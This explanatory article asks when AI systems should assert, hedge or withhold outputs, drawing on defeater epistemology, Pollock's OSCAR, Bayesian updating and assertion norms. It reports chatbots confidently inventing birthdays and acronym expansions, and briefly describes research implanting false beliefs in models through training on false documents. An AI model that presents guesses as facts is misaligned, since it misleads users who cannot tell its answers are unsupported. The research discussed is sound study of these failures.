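# When AI Systems Should Accept or Withhold Their Own Outputs: Defeating Evidence and Uncertainty

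## What does it mean for an AI system to accept its own output?

An AI system that answers questions or labels images computes an output for nearly every input, in much the same way whether or not it has good grounds for the result. A further rule, learned or built in, has to determine whether the system states the output, hedges it, checks it or withholds it. The study of that rule draws on machine learning, where researchers measure how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and on epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

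In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Instead of declining, the model gave a date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

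### Producing, accepting and asserting

A model produces an output when its computation yields one. It accepts an output when it uses that output in further steps. For example, an assistant filling in a form might enter a date and then use it to calculate an age. A model asserts an output when it presents it to someone as true. It can produce many outputs that it never asserts, such as dialogue for a villain or a guess that it tries and drops while working through a problem.

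Acceptance in this sense does not require belief. As Peters (2017) notes in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, a person can accept a claim for the sake of argument without believing it. This looser notion is useful here because nobody has settled whether language models believe anything. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, judge it plausible that models have degrees of confidence in propositions, but find the evidence inconclusive. Philosophers also dispute whether a chatbot can assert. On one view, assertion is intentional speech, so a system without intentions cannot assert. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the reply that we can call the chatbot's version "quasi-assertion" and still ask whether it passes on knowledge in the same way. The choice of label matters little to the person who reads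 the date and writes it on a card.

A model's answers to direct questions can differ widely from the information it goes on to use, so questioning it is a poor way to find out what it will act on. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful ones. Asked directly, the misled models chose the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. In a card game whose choices depended on the same facts, the false training raised the corresponding choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Tian and Rizoiu also found the opposite gap, in which models trained on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires still wrote about arson arrests after they had lost the inflated count that came with the story.

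Models can distinguish uttering words from asserting them, at least when interpreting other speakers. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a sentence in which a character, Robin, says that a gate is closed but that she doesn't believe it. This is absurd as an assertion, because asserting something normally commits the speaker to believing it, but it makes sense if Robin is reading the first half off a worksheet and then adding her own comment. When Robin was reading, the share of verdicts that she made sense rose by 53 percentage points on average if the models reasoned before answering and by 40 if they did not, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary control sentence. But the models' interpretations of a speaker did not match what the same models would have said in that speaker's place, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the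 paradox as a fact about sentences. A model can therefore recognise that assertion commits Robin to believing what she says without holding its own assertions to that standard.

Instead of asserting an answer outright, the system can qualify it ("I think it is in October"), ask which Adam Kalai the user means, look the date up, check a candidate date against a second source, hand the question to a person, or abstain. The sensible choice depends on what is missing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The natural response was to ask for context, but all three made up an expansion, including a closed-end investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

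### How a model comes to have an output

An image classifier that can label a photograph as dog, wolf or fox first gives each label a raw score, say 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program reports the label with the largest share. If the photograph shows a teapot, the shares for dog, wolf and fox still add up to 1, because the formula includes no share for anything else.

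A language model does something similar over a vocabulary of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. As Keeling and Street describe it, the network converts each token of the input into a list of numbers, relates the tokens to one another through a stack of processing blocks, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It converts the scores into probabilities, and the next token is chosen at random according to those probabilities. If the input asks who directed *Fight Club*, the first token chosen may be "David". The program appends "David" to the input and runs the network again, and the next token may be "Fincher". Abstentions are generated the same way, so the model is more likely to output "I don't know" when those words have a high probability relative to the alternatives.

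*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) defines a token's probability as the chance that the model selects that token as output, given the tokens before it. This is not the model's estimate that its answer is true. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) explain why a token's probability differs from the probability of an event.

One reason is that a model may split its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so neither string's probability is the probability of the claim. Adding up the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing helps in simple cases, but it is unclear how to count "probably heads". Another reason is that text is a skewed record of the world. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

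Token probabilities differ most fundamentally from the probabilities of events when a model is trained to give correct responses. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A system that predicts heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A system that always predicts heads is right with probability 0.60. Training that rewards correct predictions therefore pushes the token probability of "heads" towards 1, so as the system gets better at predicting, its token probabilities reveal less about the coin's actual probability of landing heads, which stays at 0.6.

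Despite these arguments, token probabilities can still be useful evidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, show some forms of agreement between probability and accuracy. This agreement has to be measured for each model and kind of question, because the probabilities would sum to 1 even without it.

### Accepting by default

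People never check most of what they believe, and many philosophers think this is appropriate. Pryor (2000), in *The skeptic and the dogmatist*, holds that when something looks to a person to be so, that experience justifies her in believing it, without her first having to justify anything else. This justification is always defeasible, meaning that further information could remove it. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, contrasts this position with one he calls entitlement. On that account, the look of a hand supports "here is a hand" only given certain presuppositions, such as that a material world exists, and people are rationally warranted in accepting those presuppositions without evidence. Both accounts allow people to trust ordinary perception without checking it, but they differ on whether experience alone is enough to justify the belief.

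Trust in what others say has a similar structure. Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the example "people are generally trustworthy" in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*. Anyone who tried to prove this by observation would have to treat trustworthy-looking behaviour as a sign of real trustworthiness, which is what they set out to prove. On the entitlement view, one may accept such a proposition without proof.

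A model also has to accept some of its outputs by default. If it had to justify each output before using it, it would never finish, since every check yields another output in need of justification. But the arguments that justify default acceptance for people don't clearly apply to models. Pryor's argument is about experience and the argument about trust is about other people, while a date that a model samples token by token is neither an experience nor a person. Entitlement may also depend on the facts. On one version that Mothilal and colleagues discuss, accepting that people are trustworthy can amount to knowledge only where people are generally reliable. For a model, one can test the corresponding condition topic by topic. As Kalai and colleagues explain, pretrained models rarely invent the capitals of countries, which recur throughout their training data, but do invent birthdays, which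 follow no pattern and may appear once or never. Default acceptance looks reasonable for the capitals and reckless for the birthdays, so a single default for everything a model produces is hard to defend.

A more radical view holds that people have no choice about accepting what they understand. *Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum 2014) defends this "Spinozan" picture, on which merely entertaining a proposition already means believing it, and rejecting it comes afterwards and takes effort. On the rival "Cartesian" picture, a person first entertains a proposition and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgment. The best-known evidence for the Spinozan picture comes from a 1990 study by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, who showed people invented definitions such as "A monisha is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants who had to identify a musical tone just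 after seeing that word tended to remember false definitions as true, as though the distraction had stopped them from undoing a belief they had already formed.

Peters doubts that the result shows so much. Distraction might itself cause people to accept statements they would otherwise be neutral about, in which case the experiment doesn't show how undistracted people respond. The effect also disappears when people have firm background knowledge. In a 2009 study by Tobias Richter and colleagues, distraction did not lead participants to accept that soft soap is edible. Work by Uri Hasson and colleagues in 2005 suggests that people can also stay neutral, since participants reacted more slowly to words that fitted an unverified statement than to words that fitted one marked true. The universal claim looks too strong, but a weaker claim still stands, that people short of attention and background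 knowledge tend to accept statements.

Something like this drift occurs when language models learn. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained models on false documents with plain notices that the content was false. The models easily spotted the notices when asked about such documents, but training on the documents still shifted their beliefs. Clear warnings weakened the effect only for the most outlandish claims, while training the models to pretend that the documents were true blocked it. The parallel does not extend to the mechanism, because the Spinozan view attributes failures to reject a claim to a shortage of mental effort, and these results give no evidence that models form an initial belief and fail to undo it when distracted.

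Text generation offers a closer parallel. Once the model has sampled the token "David", that token becomes part of the input for every later step. The model continues from what it has written unless it goes on to write that the answer was wrong or an outside program intervenes. In that mechanical sense, a language model accepts its output by producing it, and withholding that output takes an additional step.

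### What can count against an output

In philosophy, a defeater is anything that removes or weakens a justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of a bowl labeled "sugar". The label is a reason to believe that the bowl contains sugar, but that reason is defeated when the coffee tastes of salt. Law has a similar idea, since fraud can void an otherwise valid contract. The main distinctions among defeaters go back to John Pollock.

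A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that a belief is false. In an example from *In defense of hearing meanings* (Brogaard, 2018), someone sees people come in wet and concludes that it is raining, but a reliable witness then says that it isn't.

An *undercutting defeater* gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief. In Pollock's example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may well be red, but the visitor cannot tell by looking. Kelp says of a similar case in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* that the question of colour remains entirely open.

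*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about whether one's own reasoning was sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning even though the person feels clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Tiredness would raise a milder doubt of the same kind. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and it would cast equal doubt on the opposite conclusion. In the factory example, the red light matters only to someone who thinks the widgets are red. Unlike the factory visitor, Aisha also has to wonder whether her gauges and maps ever supported her answer.

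All three kinds of evidence can bear on the birthday. A civil register with another date rebuts the model's answer. Learning that the web page behind the answer is about someone else with the same name undercuts it. DeepSeek-V3's three different replies are higher-order evidence about any one of them, because a process that gives a new date on each attempt is unlikely to be recalling a fact. They also show that at least two of the dates are wrong, but not which ones. How much each discovery should lower confidence is a question for probability theory.

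A defeater can change what a system does only once it reaches the system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two kinds of defeater: facts a person is unaware of, which can keep a justified true belief from being knowledge, and the person's own mental states, which affect whether the belief is justified at all. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the difference between a correction published on the web, which the model can get only through a search, and the same correction already in its input.

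### Three measures

Deciding when to withhold an answer requires a score that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about eight of every ten answers given at 80% confidence are right. Calibrated scores can still be useless for choosing among answers. If a system is right on 60% of questions and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

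*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

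*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers. With the same five answers, it depends on the threshold below which the system abstains:

| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |

The strictest threshold removes every error but also discards the correct answer that scored 0.6. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models that differ just as sharply on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. However, o4-mini answers a slightly larger share of all the questions correctly.

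## How should a defeater change what a system accepts?

A classifier labels a patient's scan "malignant." Later, a laboratory test on a tissue sample comes back negative, or a technician discovers that the image file is corrupt. Doctors should stop relying on the label in either case. The negative test rebuts the label by suggesting that the growth is harmless, while the corrupt file undercuts the label and leaves open whether the growth is malignant.

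Ordinary deductive logic allows neither change because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In a *non-monotonic* logic, new information can remove one. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 1997) describes one of the best known, Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980. It adds rules of the form "if *a* is provable and *b* is consistent with everything known, conclude *c*". Such a rule for "birds usually fly" lets a program conclude that Tweety the bird flies, but no longer applies once the program can prove that Tweety doesn't. John Pollock, the philosopher who distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, instead modelled the arguments themselves.

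### Pollock's inference graph

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from *prima facie reasons*, which create only a presumption. An object's looking red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red, and a classifier's output of "malignant" can likewise be a prima facie reason to believe that a growth is malignant. An undercutting defeater for a prima facie reason is a reason to doubt that the premise would be true only if the conclusion were true. In the classifier's case, it is a reason to doubt that the classifier would output "malignant" only if the growth were malignant.

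A reasoner records its arguments in an *inference graph*, in which each node is one step. Some links run from a node to the nodes that support it, and others show which nodes attack which. In the simplest version of the theory, a node is undefeated if neither it nor anything it rests on is under attack. A node under attack is still undefeated if everything it rests on is undefeated and all its attackers are defeated. A node is defeated if it rests on a defeated node or if an undefeated node attacks it.

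In the scan example, the label supports the node "malignant" and the negative test supports the node "harmless". Suppose the test is the stronger reason. In versions of the theory that include strengths, an attack succeeds only if the attacker is at least as strong as its target, as Prakken and Horty explain in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. So "harmless" defeats "malignant", and not the other way round. Then the hospital learns that the laboratory tested another patient's sample, which undercuts the step from the test to "harmless" and so defeats that node. A defeated node can't defeat others, so "malignant" is undefeated again. This is called *reinstatement*. It needs no new evidence of malignancy, because the graph kept the original argument while it was defeated.

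If the two reasons are equally strong, each node attacks the other and the simple rules give neither a status. Pollock compares this to hearing from one friend that it is raining and from another, equally reliable, that it is sunny. A sensible person would believe neither. His final definition gives the same result. It considers every consistent way of labelling the nodes "defeated" or "undefeated", leaving a node unlabelled only where no consistent label exists. In one labelling, rain is undefeated and sun is defeated, and in another the labels are reversed. A belief is justified only if its node is undefeated in every labelling, so neither belief is justified here. A node that is undefeated in some labellings but not others is *provisionally defeated*. The reasoner is not allowed to accept it, but it can still prevent other nodes from being accepted.

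Default logic in its original form is more permissive. In Doerpmund's example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. The rules yield two acceptable sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. A "credulous" reasoner may pick either set, while a "skeptical" one accepts only what the two share. Pollock thinks credulous reasoning confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. If two picnic sites look equally good, a person can pick one at random. If the evidence for two diseases is tied and treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse, a doctor should wait. A system that had already picked a belief at random in each case could not tell the two cases apart.

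### How OSCAR computed defeat

Pollock turned the theory into a LISP program called OSCAR. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes how a user supplies the program with background knowledge and general patterns of inference. One pattern treats a percept with content P as a defeasible reason, of strength 0.98, to believe P. An undercutter for this pattern applies when present circumstances make such percepts unreliable. Another pattern treats a belief that something is true at one time as a reason to believe it is still true later, and this reason weakens as more time passes.

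In one of his demonstrations, an object called Fred looks red. Someone named Merrill then reports that the observer is wearing blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. OSCAR uses the first look to argue that Fred was red and still is. It uses the second to argue that Fred has turned blue, which attacks the first conclusion. Merrill's report supports a third argument, that looking blue through those glasses is a poor guide to being blue. OSCAR finds that nothing defeats the report, so the third argument defeats "Fred is blue", and "Fred is red" is reinstated.

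These statuses depend on which arguments the program has built so far. Pollock calls a belief *justified* if it is undefeated in the current graph, and *warranted* if it would be undefeated once the reasoner had constructed every possible argument from the same inputs. In a language as rich as first-order logic, no program can produce all and only the warranted conclusions. OSCAR therefore accepts conclusions provisionally and may withdraw them after further reasoning, even without new information. If its inference patterns meet certain conditions, every warranted conclusion eventually becomes and stays justified, and every unwarranted one eventually drops out. But an agent has to act before then, and it has no general way to tell whether a conclusion's status will still change.

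Pollock had more trouble with arguments that undermine themselves. Prakken and Horty give the example of a witness, John, who testifies that he is not credible. If the reasoner accepts this claim, it has a reason to distrust the testimony the claim came from. If it rejects the claim for that reason, it no longer has the reason. The 1994 definition leaves the claim without a label, so the reasoner accepts neither it nor John's other statement, that the suspect hit the victim. Pollock shows that default logic yields no acceptable set of beliefs in such cases, so either nothing is justified, including the given facts, or everything is. A chatbot that outputs "nothing I output is reliable" creates the same problem for a program that accepts the chatbot's outputs by default.

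### The scan in probabilities

The probabilistic account uses probabilities instead of statuses. Suppose 20% of the patients scanned have a malignant growth, so the odds of malignancy are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The classifier outputs "malignant" for 90% of malignant growths and 10% of harmless ones. The label is therefore nine times as likely for a malignant growth as for a harmless one, a *likelihood ratio* of 9. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. The new odds are 2.25, which correspond to a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

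A negative laboratory test has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 if it is ten times as likely for a harmless growth as for a malignant one. If the test's errors are independent of the classifier's, the system multiplies the odds by this ratio too. A corrupt image instead changes the likelihood ratio of the classifier's label. If the classifier outputs "malignant" equally often for corrupt images of both kinds of growth, that ratio falls from 9 to 1.

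| What the system has learned | Odds of malignancy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Label | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Label and negative test | 0.25 × 9 × 0.1 = 0.225 | 0.18 |
| Label and negative test, but the sample was swapped | 0.25 × 9 × 1 = 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Label, but the image is corrupt | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Label and negative test, but the image is corrupt | 0.25 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.02 |
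| Label and negative test, but the image is corrupt and the sample was swapped | 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.20 |

The rebutted label leaves a probability of 0.18 and the undercut label leaves 0.20, and most hospitals would treat these alike. When the swap is discovered, the probability returns to 0.69 for the patient with an intact image, but it can't rise above 0.20 for the patient with a corrupt one, because there is no working label to reinstate. A system that had stored only the latest probability would have no record of what should raise it again.

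Both accounts can reproduce reinstatement, but they treat weak evidence differently. A test with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 would lower a probability of 0.69 to 0.53. Under the rules Pollock used in the mid-1990s, a defeater weaker than its target had no effect. That is hard to defend for a medical test. Prakken and Horty report that from 2002 Pollock explored letting weak defeaters reduce the justification of stronger conclusions.

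Base rates enter Pollock's graph as arguments. The fact that 80% of these patients have harmless growths is a prima facie reason to think that this growth is harmless. The figure for patients whose scans the classifier labels "malignant" is more specific and undercuts that reason, much as "most penguins can't fly" undercuts an inference from "most birds fly" when the bird is a penguin. If the image is corrupt, the more specific figure can no longer be relied on, which reinstates the general one. The graph then supports "harmless", in line with the calculation, which returns to a 0.20 probability of malignancy.

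Pollock objected to treating probabilities as degrees of justification. Mathematical truths have probability 1, so on that view people were as justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it as they were afterwards. This counts against using probability to model a reasoner who hasn't yet worked everything out. It is a weak objection in the case of the scan, where the uncertainty is about the patient and the equipment.

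### Why the link has to be there in advance

The calculation for a corrupt image worked only because the system had kept the label separate from the conclusion and knew how corruption affects labels. Suppose that 5% of images are corrupt, whatever the patient's condition, and that the classifier outputs "malignant" for half of those. The overall hit and false alarm rates stay at 90% and 10%. Out of 10,000 scans, 2,600 get the label "malignant":

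| Scans labelled "malignant" | Malignant | Harmless | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 1,750 | 600 | 74% |
| Corrupt image | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |

Before the classifier runs, image corruption has no bearing on whether a growth is malignant. It does among scans the classifier labels malignant, because 25% of the scans of harmless growths in that group are corrupt, compared with under 3% of the scans of malignant ones. Learning that a scan in this group is corrupt therefore lowers the probability of malignancy from 69% to 20%.

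A system might respond to the label by raising its probability of malignancy to 0.69 and then discard the label. *Jeffrey conditionalization*, a standard rule for such direct changes, keeps the probability of everything else the same given malignancy and given its absence. This property is called *rigidity*. The system began with a 5% probability of corruption in both cases, and the update leaves both unchanged. Corruption therefore remains irrelevant to malignancy, so the system stays at 0.69 when the technician reports the corrupt file.

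Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, proved in general that if two propositions are independent, a rigid update on one of them cannot make them dependent. In his example, a jellybean looks red to someone who then notices that the lights are tinted red. Before the person sees the bean, its colour is independent of the colour of the lights. Once the bean has looked red, learning about the lights should lower confidence that it is red, but a rigid update made directly on "the bean is red" prevents this. Ordinary conditionalization is worse still, because it makes the evidence certain, and a proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever the person learns about the lights.

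The natural fix is to update on the appearance ("the bean looks red", "the label is 'malignant'") and let the conclusion follow, as the table does. Weisberg replies that appearances have the same problem. The neurology laboratory might report that the observer is bad at judging his own colour experiences, and a hospital's display might show a label that the classifier never produced. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, agrees that updating on appearances only moves the problem. He proposes a new updating rule in which the evidence an experience provides depends on the circumstances in which it occurs. If the lighting is normal, the evidence is that the object is red, but if it is trick lighting, the experience provides no evidence about colour.

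Other replies defend the existing rule. *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber, 2014) considers Sophia, who sees a sock and changes only by becoming more confident that it is red. She has no belief that vision caused the change, so she has no reason to revise it when she learns about the lighting. The lighting matters only if it is already correlated with the propositions she updates on or is among them. Huber also argues that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's, applied to a finer set of possibilities. *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (Miller, 2016) points out that conditionalization starts only after experience has directly changed some probabilities. That earlier step can revise several propositions together and need not preserve their independence.

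These replies save the rule by requiring something else to supply the link between the evidence and what could undermine it. For a person, the problem is where that link comes from. Engineers can build it in by storing the label and modelling the ways labels go wrong. But then an undercutter can change the probability only if it falls under a fault that the model includes.

### Lotteries and accepted conclusions

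Probabilities alone don't determine what a system accepts. It also needs a rule for acceptance, and the obvious rule, accepting everything whose probability is above some threshold, leads to contradictions. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a fair lottery has 21 tickets, exactly one of which wins. Each ticket has a probability of 20/21, or about 0.952, of losing, so the system accepts that each ticket will lose. It also accepts that one will win, which contradicts this. Any threshold below 1 fails in the same way if the lottery is large enough. This is the *lottery paradox*, due to the philosopher Henry Kyburg.

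Pollock's answer is the *principle of collective defeat*. If every node in a set is defeated by another node in the set, and no undefeated node outside the set defeats any of them, then all of them are defeated. In the lottery, anyone who accepts that the other 20 tickets lose can deduce that this one wins, which rebuts the belief that it loses. Since the same holds for each ticket, the reasoner should accept none of these beliefs. It can still accept that each ticket will *probably* lose.

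In support, Pollock imagines a one-dollar ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. The ticket is clearly worth buying, but someone who believed outright that it would lose should pay nothing for it. The same argument may rule out beliefs Pollock wants to keep, such as one about the colour of an object in plain view, because a large enough prize would make it worth betting against nearly any fallible belief.

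Korb (1992) raises a different objection in *The Collapse of Collective Defeat*. According to Doerpmund, Korb argues that almost any ordinary inference can be turned into a lottery. If a drum holds 97 white balls and 3 black ones, it seems reasonable to infer that the next ball drawn will be white. But if the balls are numbered, each has only a 1% chance of being drawn, and by collective defeat the reasoner may not believe of any particular ball that it won't be drawn. "White" entails that none of the three black balls will be drawn, so the reasoner may not believe "white" either. Since one can divide the possibilities this way for nearly any question, Korb concludes that the principle would leave a reasoner almost permanently undecided.

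Doerpmund thinks the objection fails because collective defeat applies only to a minimal set of conflicting beliefs. If "white" is warranted, it rules out the black balls, and only the beliefs about the white balls conflict. But this assumes that "white" is warranted, which Korb disputes. The 97 beliefs that each white ball will stay in the drum jointly entail that a black one will be drawn, and each is more probable than "white" itself. Nothing in Pollock's basic rules seems to stop these beliefs from defeating "white".

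Collective defeat also threatens beliefs that have nothing to do with lotteries. If colour vision is 99.9% reliable, then among 10,000 colour judgments at least one is almost certainly wrong, and treating them like lottery tickets would defeat them all. This is a form of the *paradox of the preface*, in which an author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Pollock replies that any argument against one claim has to assume that all the others are true. On that assumption the book is less likely to contain a mistake, which undercuts the argument. In a lottery, by contrast, assuming that all the other tickets lose doesn't make it any less certain that one ticket wins.

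Doerpmund found a case in which this solution gives the wrong result. In a lottery with a million tickets, one draw in a hundred has no winning ticket. If we assume that all but one of the tickets have lost, the probability that the draw has no winner rises from 1% to 99.99%. By Pollock's reasoning, this undercuts the belief that some ticket wins. The theory then allows the reasoner to conclude that every ticket loses, although 99% of draws have a winner.

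A purely probabilistic system avoids these contradictions by never accepting anything outright. It still has to decide which outputs to state or use, and it can do so safely only if it tracks how likely they are to be right together. Ten independent answers, each with a 0.95 probability of being right, would pass the threshold individually, but the probability that all ten are right is 0.60, so a conclusion that depends on all ten should not pass.

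### What the system has to represent

Rebutting defeaters require the least from a system. It must recognise that two claims conflict, such as "harmless" and "malignant", and estimate how strongly each is supported. It also needs to know whether its sources are independent, because two negative tests on the same swapped sample should not lower the probability of malignancy twice.

To respond to an undercutting defeater, a system needs a record of what its output rests on. Suppose an assistant gives Kalai's birthday because it found the date on a web page, then learns that the page is about a namesake. It can respond properly only if it has kept the connection between the page and the date. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner must also have beliefs about that connection. Scott Sturgeon argues that undercutting works only together with beliefs about what one's belief is based on.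 *Undercutting Defeat* defends Pollock's account for beliefs reached by inference but concedes that it is in trouble for other beliefs. *Dualism about undercutting defeat* (2024) argues that the answer depends on what is being defeated. A program can store the connection as a link in a graph, as OSCAR does, but it must check that link when the defeater arrives.

Reinstatement requires the system to keep the arguments it has stopped accepting. If the hospital's software overwrites 0.69 with 0.18 and deletes the label, it cannot restore them when it learns that the sample was swapped. A language model has one advantage because the label, the test and the report of the swap can all remain in its input, but experiments are needed to determine whether it weighs them correctly.

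Higher-order evidence is about the reasoner rather than the scan or the sample. To use it, the system needs an estimate of how reliable its own reasoning is under present conditions. In Aisha's case, that estimate is the 50% success rate of pilots at her altitude. The estimate must not come from the reasoning in doubt.

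## How sure must a system be before it asserts an answer?

Suppose the hospital's software has kept all its records and puts the probability of malignancy at 0.69. It still needs a rule for whether to report "malignant" to a doctor. Philosophers have long debated the equivalent rule for human speakers, and most set a high standard, often requiring that the speaker know the claim is true. Engineers usually set the standard according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

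### Only what one knows

Under the *knowledge norm of assertion*, one must assert something only if one knows it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Knowledge Norms*). Timothy Williamson gave the fullest early defence of this norm. Much of the evidence for it comes from ordinary conversation. *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (Turri 2016) points out that someone who asks how to convert litres to quarts will accept "Sorry, I don't know" as a reply, although the question was not about what the other person knows. Listeners can also challenge almost any statement with "How do you know that?", even if the speaker never claimed to know it. Both habits make sense if speakers must know what they assert.

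Experiments also suggest that people think a speaker should know what she asserts. In one, an employee asks Mallory, the manager of a farmers' market, whether avocados contain vitamin K. Nearly all participants thought she should tell him that they do if they read that she knew this, and almost none did if they read that she didn't. In another, Alicia looks at the water at a beach that is safe for swimming but that officials have declared unsafe because of a botched test. Participants agreed that she should tell other people it was safe if they read that she knew this, but not if they read only that she thought so or was certain of it.

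The wording may partly explain these results. Telling people flatly that Mallory "does not know" suggests that her grounds are poor. Most participants in follow-up studies still thought she should keep quiet when told that she had evidence, but they could have taken "evidence" to mean very weak evidence.

A designer can't simply program a system to follow the norm of asserting only what one knows. Knowledge requires truth, so the system would have to determine which of its answers are true before it could apply the norm. A very high probability isn't a substitute for knowledge either. A ticket in a fair 2,000-ticket lottery has a 0.9995 probability of losing, yet on the usual view nobody knows before the draw that it will lose. Knowledge depends on the kind of support an answer has, and designers can take that into account. If 99% of a clinic's patients have harmless growths, "harmless" is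 99% probable even when the image file is corrupt. The software might reasonably report the base rate, but it shouldn't present "harmless" as a finding from the scan.

### Thin evidence and useful answers

In *Assertion is Weak* (2021), Mandelkern and Dorst argue that people can properly assert things they are far from sure of. For example, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that his friend John will bring Indian food to dinner, a 25% chance of Chinese, and smaller chances of Thai and Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can answer "He'll bring Indian" without anyone finding it strange. Similarly, if Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each, a colleague who is asked who will win can answer "It'll be Claire", although her chance of winning is only 25%.

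Mandelkern and Dorst argue that speakers trade accuracy against informativeness when deciding what to assert. "John will bring something" is more likely to be true than "John will bring Indian" but gives the listener almost no information. The right balance depends on the situation. For example, a shopper who asks a clerk where to find the butternut squash wants a useful answer and can tolerate a mistake.

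Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that Liam is predicting rather than asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that speakers can't add "but I don't know that" to a prediction or a guess, just as they can't add it to other assertions. Their example is a game-show contestant who admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. Told to guess, she can answer "The war started in 1760", but not "The war started in 1760, but I don't know that it did". They tentatively suggest that speakers must act as though they were absolutely certain while making an assertion, however unsure they are. They concede that they can't explain why such a norm would exist.

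If they are right, a flat statement sounds equally certain whether the speaker is 25% or 99% sure. Liam's listener can allow for this because everyone knows that dinner plans are hard to predict. Someone who asks a chatbot for someone's birthday expects it to have looked up or remembered the date, and has no reason to suspect a guess. So the examples support weak assertion when listeners can already tell that the evidence is limited, and chatbot users often can't.

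Many philosophers think the standard for assertion depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes views on which some contexts require knowledge and others only a weaker standard, such as justified belief. A machine would need a way to work out which standard applies. The 12 language models that Zheng and colleagues tested would be poor guides, because their answers treated speakers as asserting what they believe even when their evidence contradicts it. In those answers, Robin would assert that a gate was open if she believed it was, even though her evidence showed it was closed.

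### Do chatbots assert at all?

These norms apply directly to chatbots only if chatbots make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons both for and against thinking that they do. Chatbots often provide information, switch between stating, quoting and pretending, and defend or retract earlier statements when users challenge them. But assertion may require beliefs, intentions and a grasp of what listeners think, and it is doubtful that chatbots fully have these. Williams and Bayne therefore classify chatbots as "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day and has, only partially, some of the abilities that assertion requires.

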